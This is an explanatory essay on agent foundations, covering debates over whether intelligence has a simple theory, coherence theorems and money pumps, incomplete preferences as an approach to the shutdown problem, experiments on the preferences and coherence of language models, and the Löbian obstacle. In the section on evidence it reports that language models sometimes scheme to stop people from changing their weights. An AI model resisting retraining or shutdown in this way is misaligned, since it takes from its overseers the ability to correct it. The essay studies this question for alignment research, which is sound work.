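Here w is the number of offspring, w̄ is its average, and the covariance measures how far w and z rise and fall together. Suppose half the beetles in a wood are 10 mm long and have 2 offspring each, and the other half are 12 mm long and have 3 each. The covariance is 0.5 and the average number of offspring is 2.5, so the average length should rise by 0.2 mm. Counting directly gives the same result: (2 × 10 + 3 × 12) / 5 = 11.2 mm, up from 11 mm. The equation is as exact as the one for momentum, but it doesn't explain why longer beetles have more offspring, which someone would have to find out by studying the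 beetles.

A theory of agency might well be like this, with exact laws whose inputs are hard to obtain. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that such a theory would be of limited use to engineers. People build complicated things in layers, each relying on the one below. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python does not think about circuits, because the layers underneath almost never fail. Shah thinks only very precise theories can support several layers. If a design rests on ten independent assumptions that are each 90% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 99.9% each, it is about 99%.

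Shah accepted that an imprecise theory is useful for questions close to it. For example, evolution explains in one step why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. But he thought real AI systems would be at least two layers above the theories MIRI was working on, because researchers would first have to use the theory to change machine learning and then use machine learning to build the AI. Filan replied that designers can plan for failures in the lower layers, just as computers are designed to keep working when some of their transistors break. Shah agreed that error margins would help, but doubted that a theory of agency would provide margins narrow enough to be useful.

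Shah asked whether there is a theory of rationality precise enough to build on in this way, and Demski agreed that they disagreed on this point. That weakens the charge that Ngo had attacked a straw man. Demski seems to need a theory considerably more exact than a loose comparison with evolution would suggest, though he does not need intelligence to be as simple as momentum.

According to the wiki page, Ngo doubted that a good mathematical theory exists, while Shah mainly doubted that having one would help align an AI. The page also suggests extending Shah's argument, since even a precise theory may be hard to apply to systems built without it. This matters because companies now produce AI by training neural networks rather than deriving a design from principles.

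Demski had another reason for thinking that realism mattered little. He shared Shah's pessimism about getting the theory in time to affect real systems, but he was even more pessimistic about succeeding without it. For someone with those views, even a small chance of finding the theory justifies the search. This argument depends much more on how badly the other approaches will do than on the nature of intelligence.

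### The argument from generality

Vanessa Kosoy, an agent foundations researcher, defended something close to realism. She agrees that brains are messy, but says that a theory of intelligence would describe the space of possible minds rather than brains, and that a human mind is one arbitrary point in that space. Similarly, nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, which is one arbitrary continent on one planet, but people do expect fairly simple laws about what shapes continents can take.

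Kosoy also argues that rationality is in some sense more fundamental than physics, because it includes the rules by which people find the right theory of physics. If we should expect fundamental subjects to have simple theories, we should expect rationality to have one too.

This argument is better evidence that intelligence has a simple definition than that there is a simple way to be intelligent. The rules of chess fit on a page, and so does a definition of perfect play, but nobody has found a short description of how to play well. Another commenter made a similar objection, noting that matrix multiplication algorithms become more complicated as they become faster. The best methods of thinking may also be long and hard to prove anything about.

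Kosoy replied that either some fairly simple method is close to the best, or there is an endless series of better and more complicated ones. In both cases she expects a theory that defines intelligence and relates it to the length of the program and the computing time available. Such a theory could be true without explaining how to build a mind. Ngo worried that its conclusions would be too general to help with safety. For example, it might establish that agents with more computing power do better in new environments, which few people doubt.

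Kosoy thinks the depth of theory people need depends on the danger. Engineers who worry that an aircraft will break apart need mechanics, while those who worry about the fuel exploding need chemistry. She traces the danger from AI to Goodhart's law, which applies on any hardware and in any environment. If she is right about the source of the danger, a very general theory is appropriate. Engineers would still have to check that its assumptions hold for their particular system.

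### The planets

The LessWrong user Viliam defended realism with a story about two groups of people trying to work out how the planets move. Group A is sure that the planets follow a simple rule, and guesses that they move in circles. Group B says nature is too complicated for simple rules and there will always be exceptions. Group A is wrong about the circles, but the people who eventually find the answer are its intellectual descendants. Viliam thinks Group B's attitude gives it "no energy to move forward".

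Ngo answered that the story works because planets happen to be easy to describe with mathematics, and because astronomers could only watch them. He asked what would happen if the two groups were sociologists studying happiness, or investors working out which start-ups succeed. Group B could run experiments and learn from them, while Group A might spend years on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions. Another commenter gave the example of an experiment in which shoppers bought more jam when offered fewer kinds. Supermarkets have since run thousands of their own trials and found that the effect depends on the product, the shop and the time of year.

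The history of astronomy gives some support to both men. Johannes Kepler believed that the planets followed a mathematical rule. But he gave up a promising circular-orbit model of Mars because it disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Without Brahe's decades of careful measurement, he would have had no reason to look for the ellipse. Viliam himself says that a simple model should be given up when there is enough data for a more complex one. So Kepler's example supports Group A's optimism only for people who have something like Brahe's data, and agent foundations has very little of it.

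Ngo, whose essay is the best-known statement of the sceptical case, has since written that his position shifted dramatically over several years. He now endorses something very close to the realism he once criticised, though he says he would have to reread the essay to know exactly how close. He also thinks people should treat sociology much more like physics, which is roughly the opposite of his answer to Viliam. His change of mind is not strong evidence by itself.

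### Anomalies or a patchwork

In 2026 Ngo took the realist side in the discussion of Wyeth's *We are confused about agency*. Wyeth had argued that several fields already share powerful concepts for describing agents. Ngo replied that the existing paradigm, expected utility maximisation, has anomalies and limitations which suggest that a much better one remains to be found. He compared the situation to physics before Einstein, when someone could have pointed out that many successful equations used the ordinary concepts of space and time, but would have been wrong to conclude that those concepts were sound.

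Wyeth thinks expected utility works quite well for ideal agents. For "bounded" agents, which have limited time, memory and computing power, he sees no reason to assume a clean theory exists. Different models might suit different aspects of agency. He also thinks making AI safe is more like landing on the Moon than inventing relativity, because the aim is to achieve a particular result. Ngo accepted that his argument relied on a clean theory of bounded agents existing, and that this was their main disagreement.

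Another participant appealed to the principle that a new theory should agree with the old one wherever the old one works. Momentum is a good example. The formula p = mv is only an approximation to Einstein's version:

p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

The Newtonian formula for momentum differs from the relativistic one by about 0.005% at 1% of the speed of light, but gives less than half the correct value at 90%. Similarly, a theory of bounded agents should approach the theory of ideal agents as the bounds are relaxed. Wyeth pointed out that this describes what a clean theory would look like if there were one, but is no reason to think that there is.

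Wyeth is right about the logic, and the comparison with physics has a further weakness. An anomaly in physics is a measurement that contradicts a prediction, but an agent that fails to maximise expected utility may just be a limited agent falling short of an ideal, which doesn't refute the ideal. The more troubling cases are those in which it is unclear what the ideal itself requires, such as logical uncertainty. They show that the theory is missing something, but not that a single theory could supply it, because agents can be limited in very different ways. A navigator with little time might carry a thick book of tables, while one with no room for the book would work out each position by hand, so good advice for one would not suit the other.

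Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher, drew the opposite lesson from Wyeth's comparison between agency and biological life. A biologist in 1900 knew about evolution but not about the networks through which genes switch one another on and off, and Benson-Tilsen thinks that biologist lacked fundamental concepts. He agrees with Wyeth that bounded rationality probably has no elegant and complete theory. But he thinks a subject can be full of irreducible detail and still have principles that make it far easier to understand. A laptop's operating system must handle a keyboard, a screen and many other devices, yet its design is much easier to follow than a huge pile of machine code.

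This leaves them disagreeing about what researchers should study. Wyeth would study trust between people and AI directly. Benson-Tilsen thinks researchers must first understand minds in general, because a mind that can modify itself may discard any feature that is not central to it. Wyeth adds that a theoretically justified agent can become as hard to interpret as any other after running for a while, so the theory would not guarantee that researchers could tell what the agent was thinking.

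A commenter on *agency is not a natural kind* says that expected utility is not central to the concept of agency, and mentions alternatives such as active inference, which describes organisms as acting to keep their experiences close to what they predict. If this is correct, the failure of one formal theory would be little evidence about whether a different one could succeed.

### What would count as evidence

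If realism is right, very different minds should become alike as they grow more capable. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* describes a possible sign of this. Language models sometimes scheme to prevent people from changing their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, much as an ideal agent would protect its utility function. The essay discusses whether almost any mind would do this once it was smart enough, or whether the models are imitating what people have written about dangerous AI. Researchers could test this by training similar models on text that leaves out such writing. If those models still began to protect their goals at about the same level of ability, imitation would be a much less likely explanation.

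Even that result would not amount to a simple theory. Eyes have evolved independently many times, yet biologists still have no equation for the eye. A theory would support realism more strongly if it used a few measurements of small systems to predict how a larger, differently built system would behave in new conditions. A result that gave narrow error margins for the behaviour of working neural networks would also answer Shah's main doubt. The sceptics would have the better case if every new kind of system needed its own explanation and the explanations had little in common.

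Ngo's view of bounded agents would gain support if a single set of principles covered limits on time, memory and information, and also made predictions that nobody had built into it. Wyeth's view would gain support if theories of these limits kept improving separately without converging.

Companies have built very capable AI systems without a theory of intelligence, but this does little to settle whether a simple one exists. As Kosoy observes, people also built cannons before Newtonian mechanics and engines before thermodynamics. The absence of a theory after years of searching is better evidence for the sceptics, but it is still modest because few people have worked on the problem. It would be stronger evidence if realists said in advance which partial results they expected and by when.

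## Whether the ideal agent is the right thing to study

Even if intelligence has a simple theory, the expected utility maximiser may be the wrong place to start. Researchers usually justify starting there by appealing to coherence theorems, which connect axioms about preferences with expected utility maximisation. They argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes give up things it wants for nothing. A very capable agent would avoid this, so it should behave like an expected utility maximiser, whatever its hardware or training. If they are right, studying the ideal agent can teach us something about every possible superintelligence.

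### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. It is about lotteries, which give each of several outcomes with a known probability. X ≿ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X. The lottery pX + (1−p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

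- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, or both.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every Z and every p between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≿ Y exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y.

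For example, suppose a woman prefers a week in Rome to a week in Leeds, and a week in Leeds to a week at work. Let Rome have a utility of 1 and work a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between Leeds for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of Rome and a 40% chance of work, then Leeds has a utility of 0.6. These utilities determine how she must rank other lotteries. An even chance of Rome or Leeds has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so she must prefer it to a 75% chance of Rome and a 25% chance of work, which has an expected utility of 0.75.

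The theorem doesn't mention losses, so it doesn't help show that an agent who breaks the axioms will incur them. Other results that people cite also have gaps. Leonard Savage's theorem derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities, but it also begins with axioms about preferences. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem shows that, under certain conditions, any policy that no other policy beats must maximise expected utility. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

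### Money pumps

The missing step is usually a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent holding what it started with but with less money. Suppose an agent starts with A and 10 units of money. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit for any swap it prefers.

| Trade | What the agent holds afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up A and 1 unit for C | C | 9 |
| Gives up C and 1 unit for B | B | 8 |
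| Gives up B and 1 unit for A | A | 7 |

After one cycle, the agent has A again and is 3 units poorer. It preferred each trade to keeping what it had, so it would start another cycle.

This particular pump only works on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the agent knows which trades are coming, and the offers end as soon as it refuses one. If it ever holds B, it will pay to get A. So when it holds C, accepting B means ending up with A and having paid 3 units. It prefers C to A, so it refuses. Knowing that it will refuse, it makes the first trade, paying 1 unit and keeping C, which it likes better than the A it started with, so it has lost nothing by its own standards.

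The philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets a higher standard in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). To show that rationality requires an axiom, he wants a case in which an otherwise rational agent breaks the axiom and pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Building such a case takes assumptions about how an agent should reason over time and more elaborate sequences of offers. Gustafsson offers such arguments for all four axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so rejecting completeness undermines those arguments too. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, thinks completeness is the axiom that a capable agent could most easily do without.

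### Agents with gaps in their preferences

An agent that always has to choose something can still have incomplete preferences. It can lack a preference between two options in two ways. The first is indifference, which completeness allows. A person who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot someone adds a dollar to. The second is what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. A person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg.

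A gap seems to expose an agent to a different kind of pump. Let A be the egg, A− the egg with a dollar less, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. It holds A and can swap it for B. If it does, it can then swap B for A−. Since it has no preference against either swap, it might make both and end up with A− when it could have kept A.

Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has swapped A for B has turned down A, so it must refuse A− and keep B. It has no preference for A− over B, so it loses nothing by following the rule.

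He also argues that the rule never makes a foresighted agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose an agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and that it likes B less than A. The rule forbids B, which conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer A to both B and C, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down A.

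Gustafsson would object that the rule makes the agent's choice depend on options that are no longer available. Two agents might have the same preferences, hold B and be able to swap it for A−, yet the rule could require them to act differently because one of them once had A. He thinks that what is rational depends only on the options the agent still has. Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, Thornley only needs the prediction that some capable AI systems might follow such a rule. This prediction is plausible because an AI can keep a record of what it turned down, and the rule protects it from losses.

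An agent that avoids sure losses may also pass up sure gains. Suppose the second swap leads to A+, the egg with an extra dollar. An agent that trades only when it strictly prefers the new option will refuse to swap A for B, so it will never reach A+. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* deals with this by having agents choose between whole plans. Among the plans acceptable to it at the time, the agent picks one that was not worse than any plan available earlier. "Keep A" is now unacceptable, because "swap twice and get A+" is better. The agent will end up with B or A+, both of which are acceptable to it. The article proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with incomplete preferences will neither accept a sure loss nor pass up a sure gain.

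### Whether the gaps would last

Wentworth once accepted that incomplete preferences could be harmless. The argument that changed his mind, given in *Why Not Subagents?*, is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can often do better by filling them. In the example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. Their utilities for three of the toppings are as follows.

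| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that on 30 evenings they have mushroom and could get anchovy, and on 60 other evenings they have anchovy and could get pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, John gains 60 × 2 − 30 × 1 = 90 points, but David gains 30 × 2 − 60 × 1 = 0, so he has no reason to agree. Under a better contract, John always accepts anchovy in place of mushroom, and David accepts or refuses pepperoni in place of anchovy by coin toss. On average, 30 mushroom pizzas then become anchovy and 30 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so the number of anchovy pizzas stays the same and John and David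 each gain 30 points.

The essay concludes that a single system with gaps in its preferences would have the same incentive to change itself, and would keep doing so until it behaved like a utility maximiser. This matters in practice because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful AI that won't resist being switched off. An AI with a suitable preference gap between being shut down now and being shut down later would have no reason to give anything up to affect the timing. If capable agents fill in their gaps, this safeguard might be lost.

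The essay itself lists several weaknesses, including that the friends think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and that they need to agree about which offers are likely. Thornley objects that the result depends on the veto rule, which is known to make agents miss sure gains. An agent that chose between whole plans would already pick one in which the two swaps balanced, without filling any gap in its preferences.

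Both sides seem partly right. If plans can include coin tosses, any plan with no alternative that both John and David prefer also maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. So an agent that carries out such a plan will look like a utility maximiser while the plan lasts. But its preferences did not determine the weights, and it might settle on different ones next time. The important question for the shutdown problem is whether the AI ever settles on weights that give it a reason to resist shutdown, and neither the contract argument nor the rule about rejected options shows whether it will.

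Gaps in an agent's preferences also cause a problem when outcomes are uncertain. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys the "Never Worse Principle", that an agent should not prefer one option to another that never does worse.

A raffle with 100 equally likely tickets shows how such a conflict can arise. In the first version, tickets 1 to 50 win the egg and tickets 51 to 100 win the album. To make the second version, the organiser swaps the prizes of tickets 1 and 51 and adds a cent to every prize. The chances of an egg and an album are unchanged, and the other 98 tickets win the same prize plus a cent, so it seems that the agent should prefer the second version. The organiser then does the same with tickets 2 and 52, and so on through all 50 pairs. By transitivity,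 the agent should prefer the last version to the first. But each ticket that won an egg now wins an album and 50 cents, and each that won an album now wins an egg and 50 cents. If the extra 50 cents doesn't make the agent prefer either prize to the other, the agent doesn't prefer any ticket's new prize to its old one, so it should not prefer the last version.

Thornley's proof that his rule is harmless relied on strict preferences being transitive. The raffle doesn't refute the proof, since an agent could keep transitivity by giving up the Never Worse Principle. But someone who wants to build a safe agent with gaps in its preferences has to choose which attractive principle to abandon, while an expected utility maximiser can keep them all.

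### Whether every behaviour maximises something

Shah, whose doubts about precise theories came up in the debate over realism, makes a different objection. He grants that a superintelligence might look like an expected utility maximiser, but says that this hardly limits what it will do. Take any agent at all, and let h be everything that has happened so far. Define its utility function as

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

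The agent scores 1 at every step for doing what it was going to do anyway, and would score less for doing anything else. A robot that twitches at random maximises a function of this kind. It does not gather resources or resist being switched off, and nobody can pump money out of it because it does not trade.

Shah concludes that the theorems alone cannot show that a capable AI will pursue goals in the world. He still thinks people are likely to build AI systems that do, but he bases this on facts about people and training methods.

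Defenders answer that nobody meant utility functions of that sort. The essay *a simple toy coherence theorem* restricts utility to the final state of the world. Its agent acts over several steps in a deterministic world and can always see the complete current state.

Suppose a robot can move freely between a kitchen and a hall but always stays where it starts. Let V be the value of finishing in a room. If staying in the kitchen is the best the robot can do from there, then V(kitchen) ≥ V(hall). The same reasoning from the hall gives V(hall) ≥ V(kitchen), so the values must be equal and the robot doesn't care where it finishes. By contrast, a robot that always heads for the kitchen could be maximising a function that values the kitchen more. The general theorem is that a policy fits no utility function over final states, apart from one that values all of them equally, exactly when a chain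 of such inconsistent choices links every final state.

This proof involves no trades, so it holds even though nobody is likely to run a money pump on an AI. The proof also extends to agents that are only close to optimal. If the robot always gets within ε of the best result, its inconsistent choices imply that the two rooms differ in value by at most ε.

However, the proof fails when the agent is uncertain about what state it is in, as every real agent is. It also assumes that the agent cares only about the final outcome. If the robot may value its earlier steps too, then any policy is optimal for some set of values, as Shah said. The theorem therefore shows only that if an agent cares mainly about distant results and knows what state it is in, it will lose something by choosing inconsistently. It gives no reason to think that an agent will care about distant results.

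That reason has to come from elsewhere, and training is the most plausible source. Developers reward a model when its program passes the tests or its proof is correct. A model that repeatedly undid its own work would get low scores, and training would tend to remove the habit. Economic pressure has a similar effect, since companies will pay more for an AI that gets results. This is a good argument that AI systems will care a lot about outcomes, but a weaker argument that they will care about nothing else, because developers can also reward a model for how it works, such as for asking permission before it deletes a file.

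AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends a position between these two. An agent whose choices work against each other does worse by its own standards in at least some situations, so it is under pressure to make them consistent. The pressure is stronger when those situations are common and the agent can change easily. Many people have preferences that a clever trader could exploit, but they rarely meet such a trader, so they have little reason to change them. An AI that can rewrite itself and competes with similar systems would have more reason to do so.

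### Whether agency is one kind of thing

These arguments all require that the things we call agents have enough in common for one theory to cover them. Philosophers call such a group a natural kind. Gold is a standard example, because every piece of gold has the same atomic structure, which explains its colour, density and behaviour in acid. Weeds are not a natural kind, because they are just plants that a gardener doesn't want. The word "weed" is useful, but a general theory of weeds would explain little.

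The case against treating agency as a natural kind begins with people, the most familiar agents. A person acts on a mixture of impulses, habits, emotions and rules of thumb, and often can't easily say which of them explains what she did. Calling her an agent is a convenient summary of this mixture. The summary works well between people because they are alike, but it may mislead when applied to machines that work differently. Researchers may then mistake the tidy model for what a "real" agent is, and regard every actual agent as an imperfect copy on its way to becoming one.

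The parts of agency can also come apart. A woman making tea has a goal (the tea), knowledge of her situation (where the kettle is), the ability to plan (go downstairs and switch it on), and the means to act (hands and legs). In her, these are tangled together. In other cases, different people or things supply them:

- A driver with a map program has a destination and a car, and the program plans the route without wanting to go anywhere.
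- An employee who builds a website to order plans and acts skilfully, but the goal and most of the reasons for it belong to the employer.
- A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which comes from what the patient would have wanted.
- A company has a goal in law, but it relies on its directors for all its planning.

Developers could build AI systems from separate parts joined by ordinary software. A planner with no aims of its own might be easier to check than a single system that does everything. Whether this would work for very capable AI is uncertain. A homeowner can plan a burglary of her own house to learn how to secure it, which suggests that it is possible to plan for a goal without wanting to achieve it. But in practice it may be hard to train a powerful general planner without it picking up aims of its own, which could distort its plans.

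This is the background to the proposal to replace agent foundations with the foundations of intelligent systems. Its supporters start with foundation models, the large networks that companies train on huge amounts of text and other data and then adapt for many uses. Such a model can continue a speech by a saint or a swindler, and it isn't obvious that the model shares the goals of either. If AI of this kind determines the long-term future, a theory that applies only to agents may leave out most of what matters. The proposed field would include MIRI's work as one part among several.

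"Intelligent system" covers even more than "agent", so if agents are too varied to share a theory, intelligent systems are unlikely to be more uniform. However, the proposed wider name leaves open which concept will turn out to matter.

Splitting agency into parts doesn't make the ideal agent irrelevant either. The driver and the map program together reach the destination as reliably as one agent would, and they will detour around a closed road. A company can pursue profit consistently even though no single employee does. So the coherence arguments might apply to a whole system even if none of its parts is coherent. Testing the model alone would then not be enough, and a safety researcher would have to ask what the combined system, including its people and software, tends to bring about. Companies have already moved some way from models that only answer questions towards systems that act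 for hours with tools and many copies of a model. Such systems fit the word "agent" better than the chatbots that first prompted the proposal.

A natural kind can also support a theory without having clear boundaries. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but they have learned a lot about how living things copy their genes. If systems that steer towards distant results share important features, a theory of those features would be useful even if half the things people call agents lacked them.

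### Stated preferences in language models

Experiments on language models can test whether systems become more coherent as they become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models pairs of written outcomes and asked which one they preferred. The outcomes covered subjects such as money, politics, human lives and the model's own future. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and sampled several answers. They then fitted a model in which each outcome X has an average utility μ<sub>X</sub> and some random variation σ<sub>X</sub>:

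P(model picks X over Y) = Φ((μ<sub>X</sub> − μ<sub>Y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>X</sub>² + σ<sub>Y</sub>²))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If X has a mean of 1, Y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 1, the model should pick X about 76% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. For the largest, cycles like the one in the money pump occurred in fewer than 1% of cases. Answering at random would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three outcomes, because 2 of the 8 possible patterns of answers are cycles. The larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average value of their prizes. Some of the implied values were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared to treat about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life.

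These results are evidence that more capable models give more consistent answers, but they are weaker evidence about completeness. A model that has to pick one option will pick one even if it has a preferential gap. If it always picks the first option, averaging over both orders gives a 50% preference, which looks exactly like indifference. The test with the extra dollar can distinguish a gap from indifference. If a model splits its answers evenly between the egg and the album, researchers could add small amounts of money to the egg and see whether the split changes.

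Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) question whether such preferences belong to the models at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* mainly examines attempts to measure the cultural values of language models with survey questions. They found that the results changed a lot with the format of the question, even when its meaning stayed the same, and that a model's answers on some topics poorly predicted its answers on others. They also revisited the comparison of lives from different countries. When they let the model give a neutral answer, it mostly did, and the apparent exchange rates largely disappeared.

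This casts doubt on the disturbing values in particular. It casts less doubt on the finding about cycles, because a method that produced only noise would produce many more of them. But models may give consistent answers simply because they learn from text in which people generally agree that a cure for cancer is better than a free lunch, and a larger model will reproduce these judgements more faithfully. A model could answer a questionnaire with perfect consistency and still not act on those answers when given a task.

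### Errors on long tasks

Hägele and colleagues (2026) looked at what models do when they fail. *The Hot Mess of AI* asks whether a capable AI that goes wrong will steadily pursue the wrong goal or behave erratically. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 fails like an agent with the wrong target. Its squared error is 16, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model with no consistent target might answer 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Its squared error is also 16, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error comes from variance and its incoherence is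 1.

Hägele and colleagues found that, on the tasks they tested, which included science questions and programming, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but in several settings they were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser minimising a simple mathematical function step by step. Bigger networks learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

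But their measure is a fraction, so it can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. If a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 3, its incoherence is 25%. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.8 has an incoherence of 80%, although its answers vary much less. An agent with a consistent goal and a difficult task could produce this pattern by making unsystematic mistakes. The finding is therefore compatible with the first step of the coherence argument, which concerns whether an agent's choices serve some goal. It does count against the assumption that present models already fail in the way an ideal agent with the wrong utility function would.

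Variance is also the easier kind of error to remove. If the erratic model's errors are independent, averaging four of its answers reduces the variance from 16 to 4. Averaging does not help the model that always answers 14. Not every task has answers that can be averaged, and averaging cannot correct an action the AI has already taken, such as sending an email. But developers have a strong commercial interest in reducing variance, so incoherence in a single run is a weak guide to how the finished product will behave.

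Neither group studied a system near the ideal limit, and no experiment on today's models could directly confirm or refute a claim about that limit. Experiments can test the coherence argument's prediction that systems become more consistent in what they bring about as they become more capable, at least where inconsistency wastes resources. The questionnaire results fit this prediction, but the models had nothing to lose by answering inconsistently. Inconsistency does have consequences in the longer tasks, and the trend there is less clear. A better experiment would give models of different ability long tasks in which inconsistent choices waste money or time, and let them notice the waste. If the more capable models changed their working methods to stop the waste, without being trained on that problem, this would suggest that the ideal agent is a useful guide to what models are becoming. If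 they kept losing money in ways they could describe, it would be reasonable to doubt that capability by itself produces coherence.

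## What the formal work has proved and how it can be checked

Experiments on the preferences of language models test an assumption that agent foundations shares with economics. Most of the theorems in agent foundations itself are about how an agent with limited time should reason, especially about itself and its successors. Two well-known results are representative. The Löbian obstacle is a proof that a natural kind of self-trust is impossible, and logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

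### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI's agenda includes the problem of how an agent can trust a smarter successor, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that act only on proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes their set-up as a chain of agents, each of which creates the next only after proving that doing so will achieve a goal G.

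Suppose a builder and its successor both use the same formal system, T, which has axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The builder would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action achieves G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve G.

The builder can confirm the first line by reading the successor's program, and the third line follows from the other two. The second line is the problem, because the builder also has to prove it in T.

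Let □φ mean "T proves φ", and let φ be "action b achieves G". The builder needs to prove □φ → φ for every b, because it doesn't know which action the successor will choose. But by Löb's theorem, stated in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) interprets this to mean that a proof system can trust its own proofs of a statement only when it can already prove the statement. If the builder could prove □φ → φ for "pouring acid on the circuit board achieves G", it could also prove that pouring acid on the circuit board achieves G. A system that proved □φ → φ for every statement φ would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

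The proof of the theorem is short. It uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the Löb conditions:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ.
- T proves that □φ implies □□φ.

It also uses a self-referential sentence L, built with Gödel's methods, that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". T therefore proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

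1. T proves L → (□L → φ), because that is half of the equivalence.
2. T also proves that step 1 is provable. Using the second condition twice, it proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. By the third condition, T proves □L → □□L. So it proves □L → □φ.
4. Together with the assumption that □φ → φ, this gives □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By the first condition, T then proves □L.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves φ.

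One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a slightly weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. A builder that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, where the chain stops. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would make the chain longer, but each agent could still prove less than its parent, which is odd when each agent should be smarter than the last.

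*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests that the new agent should think but not act. The old agent then only has to judge each conclusion as it arrives, rather than declare in advance that all of them will be correct. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may change.

The obstacle affects more than theorem-proving robots. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on standard logics of knowledge and belief that satisfy the same three conditions. These logics become inconsistent when they include self-referring sentences, and the paper proposes two replacements that avoid this. But the result is about idealised reasoners. A mathematician whose last hundred lemmas were nearly all correct has good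 reason to trust the next one, even without a proof that her reasoning is sound.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests a way for machines to do something similar. It describes "heuristic estimators", which revise their estimates of a quantity X in response to arguments that fall short of proof. If an estimator learns that a good argument for a large X exists, it could raise its estimate before seeing the argument, then lower it if it found a better argument for a smaller X. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this, although the paper claims only that such self-trust is plausible. So the obstacle rules out one method of approving a successor, but it is much less clear that a practical AI would need to use that method.

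### Logical induction

The digits of π show why ordinary probability theory cannot handle logical uncertainty. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it. Under the laws of probability, a statement is at least as likely as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, its probability must be zero. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give φ a probability of 10%.

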